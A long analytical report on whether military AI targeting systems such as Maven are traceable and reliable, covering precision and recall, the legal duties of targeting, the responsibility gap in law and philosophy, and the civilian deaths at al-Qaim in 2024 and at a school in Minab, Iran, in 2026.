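# Traceable and reliable military AI decisions under incomplete information and enemy deception

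## How AI enters a targeting decision, and what traceable and reliable mean

Military targeting is the process of choosing what to attack, with what weapon and when. Over the past decade, armed forces have used artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, mainly to find objects in images and sort sensor data. Most of this software provides decision support, which means it gathers, ranks or recommends targets or plans while a person decides whether to use force. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them.

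Under official US and NATO policy, military AI of both kinds should be "traceable" and "reliable". The official definitions are weaker than these words suggest, and don't guarantee that somebody could later explain every strike or that the machine will rarely err. This matters because the evidence behind a strike is often partial or out of date, and an enemy has every reason to falsify it.

### From sensor to damage assessment

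Suppose an army is hunting a mobile missile launcher, and a drone films a long vehicle parked beside a warehouse. The film is one of many observations collected by drones, satellites, radars and radio receivers, each with its own time, place and margin of error. The next step is fusion, which here means deciding whether the filmed vehicle also produced a radar return twenty minutes earlier and a radio signal from the same road. A wrong match misleads everyone who reviews the case afterwards, because they see three sources in agreement.

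A computer-vision model, a program trained on many labelled pictures, then classifies the vehicle by giving it a label such as "launcher" or "lorry" and a score for how well the label fits. If analysts accept the label, they nominate the vehicle by adding it to a list of proposed targets with a location, a reason for attacking it and usually a suggested weapon. Military lawyers and specialists in civilian harm then review the nomination, asking what the object is, who lives or works near it and what the weapon would do to those people. A commander with the necessary authority approves or refuses the strike. After an attack, analysts study new imagery to judge what the weapon hit. This damage assessment may be the first time anyone learns that the model mislabelled the vehicle, for example by classifying a water tanker as a launcher.

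The Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, is the American system that covers most of this chain. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes Maven as a flagship project dating from 2017 that picks out objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, from the military news site Sandboxx, outlines a fuller sequence. Maven takes in data from more than 150 kinds of sensors, and vision models detect, classify and locate people, vehicles and equipment. The system then nominates targets, and a separate recommender proposes a weapon for each one. Approval stays with people, according to Newsbeast's *Πόλεμος με τη συμμετοχή της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek version of a March 2026 Reuters report on the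 Pentagon's decision to make Maven a permanent programme.

The attraction of using AI in targeting is speed. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps adopted Maven. According to C4ISRNET's summary of the findings, the manual process was slow and open to error from collecting data to granting permission. With Maven, the corps matched the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which had needed more than 2,000 staff.

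Some published figures about Maven deserve suspicion. Sandboxx credits it with up to 1,000 nominations an hour, but in Probasco's study 1,000 tactical decisions an hour is a goal for the software and soldiers together. The best-known operational figure comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. That averages roughly one target every 86 seconds, but the average doesn't measure the time anyone spent on a decision, since many people work in parallel and planners normally prepare a first day's targets in advance. The total also doesn't distinguish correct strikes from mistaken ones.

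"AI" here refers to several technologies that fail in different ways. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one often does not apply to another. In the paper's survey, computer vision recognises objects, while other trained models analyse radar, thermal, audio and radio signals. Data-fusion platforms combine the feeds and can alert operators when conditions they have set are met. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, read reports and intercepted messages, answer questions in plain English and draft briefings.

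Wood and colleagues say only that vendors "advertise" language models for such drafting, but adoption is already well advanced. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military applications of models from the AI company Anthropic, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports their use in the Iran operations. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for battle management and targeting. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, noted that worries persist about how such agents are governed.

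### Who selects the target

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons classifies weapons by the operator's role, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes three categories. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, as some guided missiles do. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets with nobody intervening after activation. US policy prohibits none of the three, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the US government has said need not mean manual control of the weapon.

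People also apply the three loop terms to decision support, where they are less informative. A person who approves a Maven nomination counts as in the loop whether the review took an hour or ten seconds. Outlook India (2026) notes that the terms are not agreed legal categories, and that real control depends on how a force deploys the system and whether the operator can step in before the weapon engages.

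Two cases from the war in Ukraine show how either a person or software can choose the target. Ukraine's defence ministry describes interceptor drones that do much of the flying and guidance themselves after an operator has picked the incoming aircraft and ordered the attack. Much of this process is automated, but a human is in the loop. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a *New York Times* investigation recounted by Outlook India, operators steered the drone towards the station and onboard software then chose the precise target, apparently propane tanks. Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators reached that conclusion, but Russia has not confirmed it.

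American doctrine is moving along the same scale. According to NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and a new chapter describes a future shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that current systems do not autonomously select or strike targets, and the doctrine keeps commanders responsible whatever tool they use.

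### The legal duties

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack regardless of the software used. Distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and other military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of feasible precautions requires the attacker to do what is practicable to verify the target and to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians.

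Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that codifies all these duties, also requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. It sets a similar presumption for buildings that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools (like the one in Minab, Iran, where a 2026 strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV). The United States never ratified the protocol, but under the July 2023 revision of its Law of War Manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

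None of these rules contains a number, so if a model gives the vehicle by the warehouse a score of 0.8 for "launcher", no treaty settles whether the remaining 0.2 amounts to doubt. The score may not be a true probability either. A camera also records appearance, while legal status often depends on things it can't see, such as who is driving the lorry, what it carries, and whether the family in the next building has left. A model can sort by appearance and behaviour, but a person still has to make the legal judgement, which qualifies Sandboxx's statement that Maven tells friendly forces, enemies and civilians apart.

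### The 2020 principles, and whether they survive

The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and reaffirmed them in a May 2021 memorandum. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable in both combat and non-combat functions. The traceability principle requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, including "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reproduces the reliability principle, which requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to undergo testing and assurance of its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its service life.

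The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed earlier versions of the traceable and reliable principles in its *DIB AI Principles supporting document*. For traceability, it wanted the department's "AI engineering discipline" to be advanced enough for technical experts to understand its systems. The final text widened the audience to "relevant personnel" and left the list of things to understand almost unchanged. For reliability, the board wanted tests of safety, security and robustness, but the adopted version replaced robustness with "effectiveness". That substitution is a loss for anyone worried about an enemy who interferes with the sensors, because a system can be effective on the test range and still fail against a decoy.

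NATO set out its equivalent principles in its AI strategy of October 2021. Under "explainability and traceability", it wants AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", through reviewable methodologies, sources and procedures. Its reliability principle follows the American wording but restores robustness and mentions certification. NATO kept the principles when it revised the strategy in July 2024.

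US policy in 2026 is inconsistent. The Pentagon's January AI strategy omits the ethical principles, as Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reported, and requires "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts. GAO says the strategy redefines "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to trustworthy systems, to mean models free of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term, but does not use the word "traceable". It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons, whose 2023 version requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles.

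Still, nobody appears to have withdrawn the principles. GAO's report of October 2026 continues to treat them as the foundation of Responsible AI. The *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from June, ties its own definition to the principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", which suggests that its drafters thought the text might change. The principles seem to remain in place, but with less political support than in 2020.

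It is unclear how far the principles shape actual projects. GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) highlights the unfavorable answers. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets through which the department applies the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which partly excuses these answers. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets rest on a memo rather than a department instruction. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 planned efforts to implement Responsible AI were still incomplete as of April 2026, and that the division in charge had filled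 three of its ten posts as of February.

### What a failure rate is a rate of

The 2020 definition of "reliable" requires testing but sets no pass mark. NSPM-11 is closer to engineering usage and defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "without failure, under given conditions". A classifier can fail in two ways, so a claim that it is reliable has to specify which failure it means. A false positive occurs when the model labels something else, such as a water tanker, as a launcher, and a false negative occurs when it misses a launcher. A hypothetical test might include 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them launchers.

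| | Launcher | Other vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 40 | 20 (false positives) | 60 |
| Model does not flag it | 10 (false negatives) | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged vehicles that really are launchers: 40 of 60, or 67 percent. Recall is the share of launchers that the model finds: 40 of 50, or 80 percent. The model is also right about 970 vehicles in 1,000, so a brochure could honestly advertise 97 percent accuracy while one nomination in three is wrong. (A model that never flagged anything would score 95.)

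Precision also depends on how rare the target is. If the same model is used in a district with 5 launchers among 1,000 vehicles and errs at the same rates, it finds 4 launchers and raises about 21 false alarms, so its precision drops to 16 percent. A reported success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure it is and where the test took place. In tests that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. A commander reviewing a nomination would instead want to know what share of the objects the system flags in that particular area are correctly identified.

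### A traceable system and an unexplained strike

Suppose the vehicle by the warehouse was a water tanker and people died. Investigators ask for the system's documentation and get everything the 2020 definition lists. They can see which images the model was trained on, who labelled them, which design choices the engineers made and how each version scored in tests. This is system traceability, the ability to audit how a system was built. The documentation may even show that the model tends to confuse tankers with launchers.

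Investigators cannot learn from them why this tanker died on this afternoon. For that they need decision traceability, the ability to reconstruct a single decision: which images and signals went in and how old they were, what label and score came out, what the operator's screen displayed, and who approved the strike. The definition of "traceable" requires none of this, so a force could meet it in full without keeping any record of the individual case.

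"Operational methods" and "auditable methodologies" could be read broadly enough to include logs of use, but the phrases describe what personnel should *understand* about a technology. Understanding how a system generally works doesn't provide a record of what it did on a particular occasion. Pentagon practice also leans towards the narrow reading. A software instruction that took effect in September 2026, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, calls for teams that write code with AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets, partly for traceability. That is a sensible rule for software, but it covers only how the software is built. NSPM-11's "controllability" comes closer to covering individual decisions because it includes the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes, but it doesn't require a record of each decision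 either.

Decisions are harder to trace with an autonomous weapon because no operator saw the final target on a screen or approved it individually. Investigators have to recover the activation, the target profile, the area and whatever the sensors registered in the last seconds, but the weapon may well destroy its own memory on impact. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had to work backwards from a computer in the wreckage.

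## Why accountability depends on reconstructing the decision

On the night of February 2, 2024, American aircraft attacked seven sites in Iraq and Syria in reply to a drone attack that had killed three US service members in Jordan. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, a strike on a parked car killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. Later that month, Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* quoted Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Moore said that Project Maven's AI algorithms had helped to narrow down targets for more than 85 strikes on February 2. Moore added that people checked every step that involved AI and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off".

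Two years later Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, and the British newspaper The Independent asked the US military whether AI played a part in al-Rawi's death. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) gives both replies. A Central Command spokesperson first said that after an internal investigation there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 Moore had described.

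The same gap in the records could explain both replies, although they look contradictory. Investigators will find no indication of AI if nobody used it, or if nobody recorded where the nomination came from. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argues in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) that the second reply means the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments. That goes somewhat further than the evidence, because Central Command also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the collateral damage estimate, so it presumably had something to review. The strike may also have fallen outside Moore's 85, since Airwars's incident file cites an unnamed American official who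 said that aircraft hit a few "dynamic" targets that appeared as the mission began. Whichever explanation is right, Central Command could not or would not trace the death to the information that led to it.

The reported death toll also changed. The *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024), published in December 2024 by CJTF-OIR, the American-led task force in Iraq and Syria, attributes two civilian deaths to that night's strikes near al-Qaim and the Syrian town of al-Mayadeen. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) lists one, at al-Qaim. The unit involved interviewed no witnesses and did not visit the site.

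A record of the decision could settle whether the target was the car, someone in it, or one of the weapons stores that local people said armed groups kept in the neighbourhood. If Maven flagged something, the record could also show what label it gave and whether an analyst checked that label against another source. It could also show whether the planners expected a bystander or an empty street. This matters for proportionality, because a death that planners foresaw and weighed raises different issues from one that followed a mistaken label.

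### What each kind of accountability has to prove

*Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) describes accountability as a relationship in which one party must answer to another for certain outcomes. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), this relationship requires identifiable actors, a body that can question them, the possibility of consequences, and records. Kinds of accountability differ considerably in who must answer and what the other side must prove.

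A criminal court has to determine the accused person's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge, and its war crime of attacking civilians covers only people who intentionally directed the attack at civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard in its 2003 Galić judgment, accepting recklessness but not negligence. Suppose an analyst approved the strike on the water tanker after seeing a sharp picture labelled "launcher" with a score of 0.95. That looks like an honest mistake. If the screen showed an hour-old blurred picture, a score of 0.55 and a warning that the model confuses tankers with launchers, the same approval may have been reckless. The physical damage would be the same in both cases, so a court needs to know what was on the screen.

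Intent is even harder to prove when the weapon picks the target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators of the Russian drone that struck the Zaporizhzhia petrol station selected a category of target, not a victim. On this view, a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if the weapon kills unforeseeably while it is out of contact.

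Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit. The prosecution has to show that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Much of the evidence is paperwork, such as test reports, analysts' complaints and earlier damage assessments, together with proof of who received them. If three previous strikes had mistakenly hit tankers and the reports reached the commander, it is easy to argue that the commander should have known. But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and software can't commit one. When a model errs and everyone who relied on it acted honestly, there is no underlying crime, so a prosecutor has to rely on the commander's own decision to use the system.

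International law attributes the acts of armed forces to their state, so a state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare obliges a state to pay compensation where its forces break the rules. A claimant must still show a violation, and a civilian death is not in itself a violation. Whether an attacker took feasible precautions depends on what it knew and what else it could have checked in the time available. CJTF-OIR stated that the available information showed the coalition had taken "all reasonable precautions" in the cases it closed, including al-Rawi's. An outsider cannot test that claim without the underlying records.

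To succeed in a claim against the company that supplied the software, a plaintiff must show that a defect caused the death, which requires knowing which version of the model ran and what it produced. Kroll notes that vendors often disclaim liability for software and that product-safety claims are hard to establish anyway. American law protects military suppliers further. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected claims against the government and the makers of the Aegis air-defence system over the Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down, because the deaths arose from combat. Better records of wartime strikes may therefore be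 more useful to historians than to plaintiffs, at least in American courts.

Internal learning requires the least proof, and a missing record probably harms it most. Under Pentagon policy, the six purposes of civilian-harm assessments include documenting the causes of harm and learning from them. This worked in a simpler case in the Department of Defense report, where assessors recommended a fence after a child died on a weapons range in Syria in February 2024. For al-Qaim, the report gives no cause beyond the air strike and recommends no change. There may have been something to learn, since US officials have told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in some conditions, and Airwars gives the changeable desert of western Iraq as an example. If a force can't tell which strikes used the model, it can't calculate how often the model is wrong in combat.

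### The responsibility gap

Even a complete record might lead to nobody. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made this argument about learning machines in 2004, and Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, trace the debate that followed. It runs roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could control it and, to a reasonable degree, foresee it.
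2. A learning machine works from patterns in its data and may go on changing in use, so its makers and operators can neither fully control nor foresee what it does.
3. Some harm therefore results from behaviour for which no person meets the conditions in premise 1.
4. The machine can't take the blame, because it can neither suffer punishment nor bear guilt.
5. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

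Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the argument to weapons and added the moral premise that people can fight a war justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. Sparrow argued that programmers who disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong target have passed that risk to its users. The officer who ordered the weapon into action didn't choose the target, and blaming the officer becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous. Sparrow also considered punishing the machine and found the idea meaningless. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical, and his reasoning doesn't depend on how often they err.

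The second premise is open to doubt. Nobody can foresee which vehicles a classifier will mislabel, but tests can show roughly how many. In the earlier hypothetical test, one flagged vehicle in three was not a launcher. A commander who knew this and ordered attacks on every flagged vehicle could hardly claim that hitting a lorry was unforeseeable. This argument is weaker when the error rate is unknown, as it often will be in new terrain or against an enemy who uses decoys, but even then someone chose to field the weapon in those conditions.

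The gap should also be narrower for decision support, because a named person approves each strike. Lima and colleagues caution that software sold as an aid can make the decisions in practice if people stop using their own judgement. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, also see a gap in battle-management software, where interactions between components may produce bad intelligence or inaccurate targeting that nobody programmed.

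### Who could answer for the machine

One reply is that whoever deploys the weapon is accountable for it. The law-of-war scholar Michael Schmitt defended this view in 2013, and *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) gives a general argument for it. People who field a system have judged it fit for a purpose, so others can ask them for their reasons even if its inner workings are obscure. Similarly, we hold doctors to a standard of care even though they can't foresee every outcome. Kroll would call it malpractice for the people in charge to field an inadequate tool.

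This reply seems right about where to look, but it changes the charge against the officer to carelessness in fielding a weapon, which the law of war crimes does little to address. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that when a jammed drone flies on without a link to its operator, it may be impossible to verify afterwards what its sensors registered or what it aimed at. Other philosophers suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance. This would guarantee that someone is named as responsible, though that person might not be to blame.

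In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for designing systems that remain under "meaningful human control". *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people in charge of it. A weapon that attacks anything shaped like a launcher fails this condition if its users care whether the vehicle is a military objective and the weapon can't respond to that difference. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designed or used the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to accept that others may hold them responsible. Traceability is a separate requirement despite the similar name, because it concerns evidence rather than a person's understanding.

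The two conditions are useful before deployment, because an army can refuse a system that fails them. They are less useful to an investigator who discovers afterwards that nobody met the tracing condition. To discover this, the investigator needs records, such as those showing what training the operator received and which warnings reached the commander.

In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof accepts that criminal law may find nobody guilty when a state's autonomous weapons seriously violate the law of war. She proposes making the state liable, without proof that any person was at fault. The 1972 Space Liability Convention is a loose precedent, since it makes a state that launches a space object absolutely liable for damage it does on the ground.

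For a family like al-Rawi's, this could matter more than any prosecution, because they would not have to prove what an officer in another country was thinking. They would still have to show that an autonomous weapon caused the harm. A state that has "no way of knowing" whether AI was involved in a strike could defeat such a claim at the outset, unless the rule put the burden of proof on the state or covered every strike regardless of technology. Compensation also doesn't settle who should do what differently. Kroll's example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself in 1996 after its software crashed 37 seconds into the flight. The European Space Agency clearly bore the cost, but the inquiry spread responsibility across programmers, designers, testers and managers, and no individual answered for the failure.

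### The case for traceability

Kroll proposes requiring enough evidence for others to judge the people in charge. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) presents traceability as the principle that makes accountability workable in computer systems. Traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Kroll derives software requirements, such as a transparent design process and reproducible results, from the versions of this principle in AI policies around the world. He then compares these requirements with the tools engineers have, such as structured logs, and finds that the tools still fall short.

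Kroll's 2020 chapter explains most clearly why accountability depends on reconstructing the decision. Engineers usually set a rule and then verify that the system obeys it. That works for a bridge that must carry a given weight, but not for a rule that needs interpretation, such as the ban on "excessive" civilian harm. A reviewer can still judge a particular attack afterwards, given a faithful account of it. For Kroll, that account must match what happened and stay intact until the review, and the reviewer and anyone who relies on the verdict must be able to verify both. The account needn't explain every computation inside the model, just as a human official isn't expected to explain the firing of individual neurons.

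Kroll leans towards what the previous section called system traceability. The 2018 paper recommends publishing the assumptions and choices behind a system rather than explaining each of its behaviours. This is sensible for credit scoring, where a regulator cares about the pattern across thousands of decisions, but less adequate for a strike, because the legality of each attack depends on what the attacker knew at the time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* comes closer to what an investigator needs, since it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given moment. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, calls for AI systems to support forensic analysis when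 a criminal investigation requires it.

Reconstructing the decision lets investigators test Matthias's argument case by case, though it does not refute it. Sometimes the file will show that an engineer reported the problem with tankers and a manager shelved the report, so someone was responsible and only the evidence had been missing. In other cases, everyone will have done their job and the model will have erred anyway. Those cases leave a real responsibility gap, and something like the liability Crootof proposes may be the only remedy.

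### Secrecy, scapegoats and inaction

Armies classify their targeting records, so the people with the most reason to ask about them usually can't read them. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* describes the American drone programme, whose first official accounting put non-combatant deaths over almost eight years at 64 to 117. Independent estimates ranged from 207, which excluded Somalia, to 801. Some of the secrecy is justified. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* warns that an enemy with access to audit tools could work out how an algorithm operates and attack it.

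Kroll's model can accommodate secrecy because the reviewer may be an inspector or a court with clearance. The public and the bereaved then have to trust a body whose work they can't check. This seriously limits who can hold an army to account, but it is a poor reason to keep no record. The New York Times eventually obtained more than 1,000 American civilian-harm assessments, and outsiders have been learning from them since.

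A record can also lead people to blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over events. She argued that this protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A decision log could easily make this worse, because it records who approved a decision and when, but may not record the decisions to buy the system, to set its alert threshold low or to demand 80 targets by dawn.

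Lima and colleagues also observe that the users of an algorithm can absorb responsibility from its designers simply because they are closer to the harm. They favour reviewability, an approach from Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues that extends record-keeping to the whole process, from commissioning a system through building and using it to any later investigation. For a strike, the records would cover the officer who accepted the software and the one who set the pace of work, as well as the operator. A command could still blame the operator, but the operator's lawyer would have records of the officers' roles to use in response.

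Even a perfect record compels nobody to act, and Kroll accepts this objection, since records that people ignore do little for accountability. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), which deals with AI agents that write software, finds that a trace can establish how things relate without settling whether the reasons were good enough. For example, a flawless log might show a score of 0.8, an approval nine seconds later and a driver's death. Someone with authority would still have to decide whether 0.8 and nine seconds were acceptable.

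The United States had already accepted that its strike killed al-Rawi, a civilian. His family received a two-line letter of condolence, and his brother said in March 2026 that no compensation had followed. Neither the United States nor Iraq belongs to the International Criminal Court, so the American military itself would almost certainly have to handle any prosecution. The Pentagon also has less capacity to learn from such cases than it once did. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops ways to prevent civilian deaths, had 9 permanent staff at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, down from 40, according to Thairath Online.

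## How missing, outdated and conflicting information produces wrong targets

The American military could not establish what information the al-Qaim strike was based on. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. In this case the crucial information existed years before the attack, but in a system that was not linked to the targeting database. None of the published accounts suggests that Iran had deceived anyone, and the error seems to have been the Americans' own.

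Most of the detail comes from officials who described an unreleased Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg on condition of anonymity. The Los Angeles Times carried two of Bloomberg's reports, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) in June and *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) in September. The officials said they could share only part of what they knew, and the public can't check their account against the inquiry itself. They blame an accumulation of small decisions. That explanation is plausible, but it also reduces the blame on anyone who made one of those decisions.

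### The chain of errors at Minab

The school building once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A March article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) uses old satellite images to date the wall between the school and the compound to about a decade ago. By 2017 the school appears to have had its own walls and entrances, and a 2018 image shows bright paint, a football pitch and play markings. The Guard stayed next door, with living quarters about 165 yards away. The error was easy to miss because the old database entry was still correct for the rest of the compound, and checking only whether the Guard still used the site would not have revealed that the school was now separate.

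In 2019 an analyst studying possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and wrote remarks about them in a digital intelligence tool, but the remarks never reached commanders. Others reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, and nobody corrected the targeting database. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

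That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. GAO found in 2020 that it could not meet current needs. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists. A single false entry can therefore put a school on a target list and keep it off the no-strike list.

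Targeting officials also used satellite images that were about seven years old and, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the dates, because images of that age would come from around early 2019, after the wall and the play markings had appeared. The officials may have had older or coarser images than the commercial ones. Or they may have seen the school and mistaken it for a Guard facility because their file listed one. Newer images would have solved only the first problem.

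Haste made the error less likely to be corrected. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow. Planners fed the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare target lists, but with Maven they did much of the work in several minutes. Doctrine also includes target vetting, in which officials re-examine the intelligence behind a target, including new imagery and any disagreement over what the target is. Vetting is optional, though one former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command did vet targets before the war, so either it did not vet the school or the vetting failed to catch the error.

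No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for this work, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The officials also blamed a decision to leave the specialists out of planning. Their review was customary but not required, and it might not have caught the error. But it would have started by mapping the civilians around the target, so it would probably have relied less on the old label than the other checks did.

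Some Central Command staff expected Maven itself to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it isn't clear why. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, and said that users' expectations of such tools quite often differ from the contract. After the strike, Palantir built a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore feasible, but Maven apparently lacked it at the time of the strike.

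Other accounts blame the software less. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* states its sources' view in its title, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who think the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended. This is compatible with Bloomberg's version, because software that passes on a false record is working as designed. The record does more harm when the same software helps an army attack 1,000 targets in a day.

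### The UN finding and the unreleased report

By March 11, US military investigators had preliminarily concluded that American forces carried out the strike, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the full inquiry and submitted it in April. The military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, but by July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). President Trump had earlier suggested that Iran was at fault, but in July he said that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

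In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* quotes the mission's finding that the failure to update the targeting databases and verify the building "went beyond mere negligence". In the mission's view, the United States acted recklessly because it aimed at the school while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. The United States did not respond to the mission's requests for information, and the Department of Defense declined to comment on the report. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians.

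Bloomberg's account makes it harder to apply the finding of awareness to any one person. The analyst who noticed the changes didn't choose the target, and the people who chose it apparently never saw the analyst's remarks. The mission attributes awareness to the United States as a whole, which may be enough to establish state responsibility but would not be enough to convict an officer. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, also thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's statement that American planners had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, a point that remains unsettled. If they did, they had a more recent reason to attack than the old database entry, and failed to verify that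 too.

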